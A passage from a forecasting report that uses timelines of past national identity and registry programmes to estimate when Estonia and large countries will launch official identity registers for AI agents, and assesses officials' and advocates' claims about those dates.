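A reasonable judgement is a 50% chance that the bill passes before the election, a 25% chance that a later government passes it about a year afterwards, and a 25% chance that it never passes. The calculation also includes a 10% chance that the project ends before launch even if the bill passes, as three of the programmes in the pooled table below did.

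| | End of 2027 | End of 2030 | End of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months since the decision | 18 | 54 | 114 |
| Multiple of the 22-month plan | 0.8 | 2.5 | 5.2 |
| Launched, if the law passes before the election | 20% | 91% | 98% |
| Launched, if the law passes a year later | 0% | 84% | 98% |
| Launched, with all the risks included | 9% | 60% | 66% |

The 2030 figure, for example, is (0.50 × 0.91 + 0.25 × 0.84) × 0.9, or 60%. After 2030 the probability hardly rises, because by then a code that has not launched has probably been abandoned.

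The schedule curve may still be too optimistic, because it starts from a project's final business case, while Estonia's 22 months start from an announcement. Early signs are mixed. According to the Estonian Government, most of the projects that the same advisory board approved in April 2026 were still in analysis, market consultation or tendering in June, though one, an AI skills programme, had already run 35 workshops.

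### The pooled record

The large countries have no plan that a schedule ratio could apply to, so their forecast is based on how long earlier programmes took. The table combines the dated programmes from all four groups. The first column gives months from the decision, and the second gives months from the launch.

| Programme | Decision to launch | Launch to general use |
|---|---|---|
| **National identity** | | |
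| UK: One Login | About 9 | Unfinished at 62 |
| Kenya: Maisha Namba | About 12 | Unknown |
| India: Aadhaar | 20 | 45 |
| Kenya: Huduma Namba | 23 | Ended at 11 |
| Estonia: state app | 30, from the pilot | Unknown |
| Estonia: ID card | 35 | 34 |
| UK: Verify | 43 | Ended at 101 |
| Japan: My Number Card | 54 | 81 |
| Germany: identity card | 68 | Unfinished at 170 |
| UK: identity cards | 72 | Ended at 6 |
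| US: REAL ID | 85 | 120 |
| UK: digital ID of 2025 | Cancelled at 10 | |
| Australia: Access Card | Cancelled at 19 | |
| Switzerland: first e-ID | Cancelled at 33 | |
| Switzerland: second e-ID | Unfinished at 60 | |
| **European wallet** | | |
| 27 states, counted as three cases | 1 state at 42, 2 by 63, 24 unfinished at 66 | Unknown |
| **Registers of machines and companies** | | |
| Legal Entity Identifier | 21 | Unknown |
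| US: ownership register | 36 | Ended at 15 |
| US: caller authentication | 37 | 60 |
| US: drone Remote ID | 74 | Unknown |
| EU: EUDAMED | 108 | Unknown |
| **Fast builds** | | |
| Ukraine: Diia | 4 | 46 |
| EU: COVID certificate | 6 | 5 |

The 27 wallet states count as three cases because they all waited for the same rules. The 42-month entry is Italy, assuming it was one of the three states that had delivered by September. The ownership register is listed as ended, although it may have narrowly reached half of its companies before the Treasury exempted them. The entries for One Login and the Estonian app are approximate, because only the year of One Login's decision is known and the Estonian app's start date is that of its pilot.

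With the wallet weighted this way, the table holds 25 cases. The next table shows the results of applying the method for competing outcomes to them. Its last column shows the results of the same method for the 13 launched programmes with usable enrolment figures, counting time from launch.

| Years | Launched | Cancelled before launch | Still under way | Reached general use, years after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
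| 1 | 16% | 4% | 80% | 8% |
| 2 | 28% | 8% | 64% | 8% |
| 3 | 40% | 12% | 48% | 15% |
| 4 | 48% | 12% | 40% | 31% |
| 5 | 52% | 12% | 36% | 38% |
| 6 | 67% | 12% | 21% | 38% |
| 7 | 74% | 12% | 14% | 48% |
| 8 | 81% | 12% | 7% | 48% |
| 9 | 88% | 12% | 0% | 48% |

The figures in the cancellation column are almost certainly too low. The table includes all five registers and both fast builds because they launched, and it leaves out plans that ministers quietly dropped. The later rows are also based on five slow programmes.

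These chances apply to a plan on the day a government announces it. Estonia's plan is nearly six months old, so it can no longer launch as fast as Diia or the COVID certificate, which had both launched by month 6. Excluding those two leaves 92% of the programmes. Estonia's plan reaches month 18 at the end of 2027. By that month, 16% of all programmes had launched, including the 8% that launched in the first six months, so the updated chance is (16 − 8)/92, or 9%. The same calculation gives 48% by the end of 2030 and 87% by the end of 2035.

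The 2027 figure matches the one from the schedule curve. The pool's figure for 2030 is lower (48% against 60%), partly because many of its programmes had to enrol a whole population. Its figure for 2035 is higher because the pool contains too few abandoned plans and does not include the risk from the March election.

### A register in a large country

None of the nine large governments has publicly committed to an agent register, so the forecast has to cover both how often such governments commit and how long they then take to deploy.

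The first part has very little data behind it. Emerging Europe's *Estonia aims to be first to give AI agents official digital IDs* dates an early proposal for an agent directory, from researchers working under the security organisation OWASP, to 2025. CPO Magazine's *Estonia Plans Digital IDs for AI Agents for Accountability Purposes* called Estonia's plan the first concrete government proposal of its kind. So the nine governments have had about a year and a half to commit, and none has. Statisticians often handle a count of zero by adding half an event or one event, which here gives 0.33 to 0.67 commitments a year.

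The true rate could lie outside that range. It would be higher if agents start to cause expensive fraud. It would be lower if private products are good enough, and Emerging Europe notes that companies already sell tools for registering agents. European governments might also prefer to wait for Brussels. Euractiv's *Estonia to give digital identities to AI agents* reports that the European Commission did not immediately answer when asked whether it planned to extend the European wallet to agents. The calculation therefore gives equal weight to a slow case of one commitment every five years (0.2 a year) and a fast case of four every five years (0.8 a year).

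Suppose commitments come halfway through each year on average. By the end of 2030, a government that committed in 2027 would have had three and a half years, and the pooled record gives it a 44% chance of having launched. The chances are 32% for a commitment in 2028, 16% for 2029 and 8% for 2030. These add up to S = 1.00. At a rate of r commitments a year, the expected number of launches is r × S, and if launches are independent the chance of at least one is

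P = 1 − e^(−r × S)

That comes to 18% in the slow case and 55% in the fast one, or 37% on average.

China needs separate treatment because its national standard for identity codes may be the first step towards a compulsory register. The calculation assumes a one in three chance that it is. If so, the Chinese plan is about as old as Estonia's and has the same 48% chance of launching by the end of 2030. China's overall chance is therefore a third of 48%, or 16%.

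The chance that neither route produces a register by then is 0.63 × 0.84, or 53%, so the chance that at least one does is 47%. The same steps give 7% by the end of 2027 and 84% by the end of 2035, when S will have grown to 4.4.

The forecast for general use multiplies each year's expected launches by the chance of reaching general use in the time that remains. For example, a register that opens in mid-2029 has 18 months left before the end of 2030, and only 8% of past systems reached general use that quickly. The result is under 1% by the end of 2027, 5% by the end of 2030 and 38% by the end of 2035.

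Requiring registration could speed this up. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a state-backed registry that ties every AI system to a legally responsible person, and argues that organisations should admit only registered agents. If banks and agencies did that, people would enrol as soon as their agents needed access, much as Indian welfare recipients did with Aadhaar.

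### Adjusting for AI

Most programmes in the table date from before AI could write much software. AI might shorten such timetables by 10% to 50%. The forecast uses 20%, so 54 months count as about 68 months on the curves, or 25% more.

| Event | End of 2027 | End of 2030 | End of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia opens its agent code | 9% → 18% | 60% → 63% | 66% → 67% |
| One of nine large countries launches a register | 7% → 10% | 47% → 52% | 84% → 87% |
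| Such a register reaches general use | Under 1% | 5% → 7% | 38% → 43% |

AI makes the largest difference to the forecast for an early Estonian launch, but that forecast is also the least reliable, because it depends on the guess about projects that finish early. AI barely changes the 2030 and 2035 figures for Estonia, because the main risk by then is that politicians have dropped the code, which faster software development would not prevent.

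The most useful new evidence will come soon, when Parliament either passes the bill before the March election or lets it lapse. If the bill passes, the chance that Estonia's code opens by the end of 2030 rises from 63% to 85%, and the chance that it opens in 2027 doubles to 36%. If it lapses, the 2030 figure falls to 41% and a launch in 2027 is no longer feasible.

### How much the choice of past programmes matters

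The next table repeats the calculation using each class of programme on its own, before the adjustment for AI. The three figures in each cell are for the end of 2027, 2030 and 2035. Estonia's column is based on how long past programmes took, so it leaves out the separate estimate for the bill.

| Past programmes used | Estonia's code | Register in a large country | General use in a large country by 2035 |
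|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9%, 48%, 87% | 7%, 47%, 84% | 38% |
| All except fast builds | 9%, 48%, 87% | 3%, 41%, 83% | 21% |
| National identity | 13%, 53%, 80% | 4%, 45%, 83% | 22% |
| European wallet | 0%, 4%, at least 11% | 0%, 3%, 25–80% | No data |
| Machines and companies | 0%, 60%, 100% | 0%, 45%, 85% | 26% |
| Fast builds | Already slower than both | 37%, 75%, 92% | 87% |

For a large country, the forecast based on national identity systems is almost the same as the one based on registers of machines and companies. That is reassuring, since it was unclear which of them an agent register resembles more. The forecast based on the wallet is the lowest because most states have not finished theirs. Its range for 2035 is wide because the remaining 24 could launch within a year or never.

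The general use forecast is much less stable, falling from 38% to 21% if we exclude Diia and the COVID certificate. Even after allowing for AI, a chance of about one in three by 2035 is easier to defend than the calculated 43%.

For the launch of a register in a large country, the assumptions about commitments matter more than the class of past programmes. Using all the past programmes, the 2030 forecast is 31% in the slow case and 62% in the fast one. It is 37% if China's standard has nothing to do with a register and 67% if the standard is definitely the start of one. Counting every cancelled programme twice, to make up for those that left no record, lowers the forecast only from 47% to 43%. The most useful new evidence would therefore be a large government announcing a register, and above all a Chinese law making the new codes compulsory.

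### The dates that governments and advocates give

There appears to be no published probability or prediction-market question about a state agent register to check these figures against. The closest comparison is ABI Research's older observation that the Scandinavian identity wallets took five to six years. The same timeline, starting in June 2026, would put Estonia's launch between mid-2031 and mid-2032. The forecast here is faster, passing 50% during 2029, mainly because Estonia only has to add a second code for people who already have one.

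Few of the official and advocates' claims contain a date at all, so the table also tests what they imply.

| Claim | What it implies | Chance on these curves | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Minister Michal: Estonia can be the first country | Estonia launches before anyone else | A little over 50% against the nine large countries | Plausible |
| Information System Authority: project ends in April 2028 | The code is open by then, if read as a launch date | About 26% | Early |
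| Ilves: the code is a modest extension of existing systems | A quick launch, in no stated year | Cannot be placed | Too vague |
| Cossa: tests of a shared identity service in autumn 2026 | Pilots inside government | Outside all three events | Plausible, but says little about the public |
| China's regulator: one framework for all agents' identities | A national system, in no stated year | Cannot be placed | Too vague |
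| Blycha and colleagues: states must keep pace with commercial use of agents | Registers very soon | 10% for a large country by the end of 2027 | Too vague, and early if it means 2027 |

The figure for Michal's claim comes from multiplying, for each year, the chance that Estonia opens its code by the chance that none of the nine has yet opened a register. It would be lower if the comparison included small countries, several of which could move as quickly as Estonia. The claim does not cover whether people will use the code.

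The April 2028 date is early only as a launch date, since the authority can meet its own commitment with a pilot.

Ilves may well be right that the extension is modest. The forecast already accounts for this by starting from a 22-month plan for Estonia instead of the 54-month median for national identity systems.

Blycha and colleagues warn that broad economic instability is likely unless states match the speed and scale at which companies deploy agents. Their warning could be correct even though their timetable is unlikely. These figures imply about a 90% chance that no large country will have an agent register by the end of 2027. For at least the next year, banks and agencies in those countries will probably have to rely on private checks or on the agent's user signing in.
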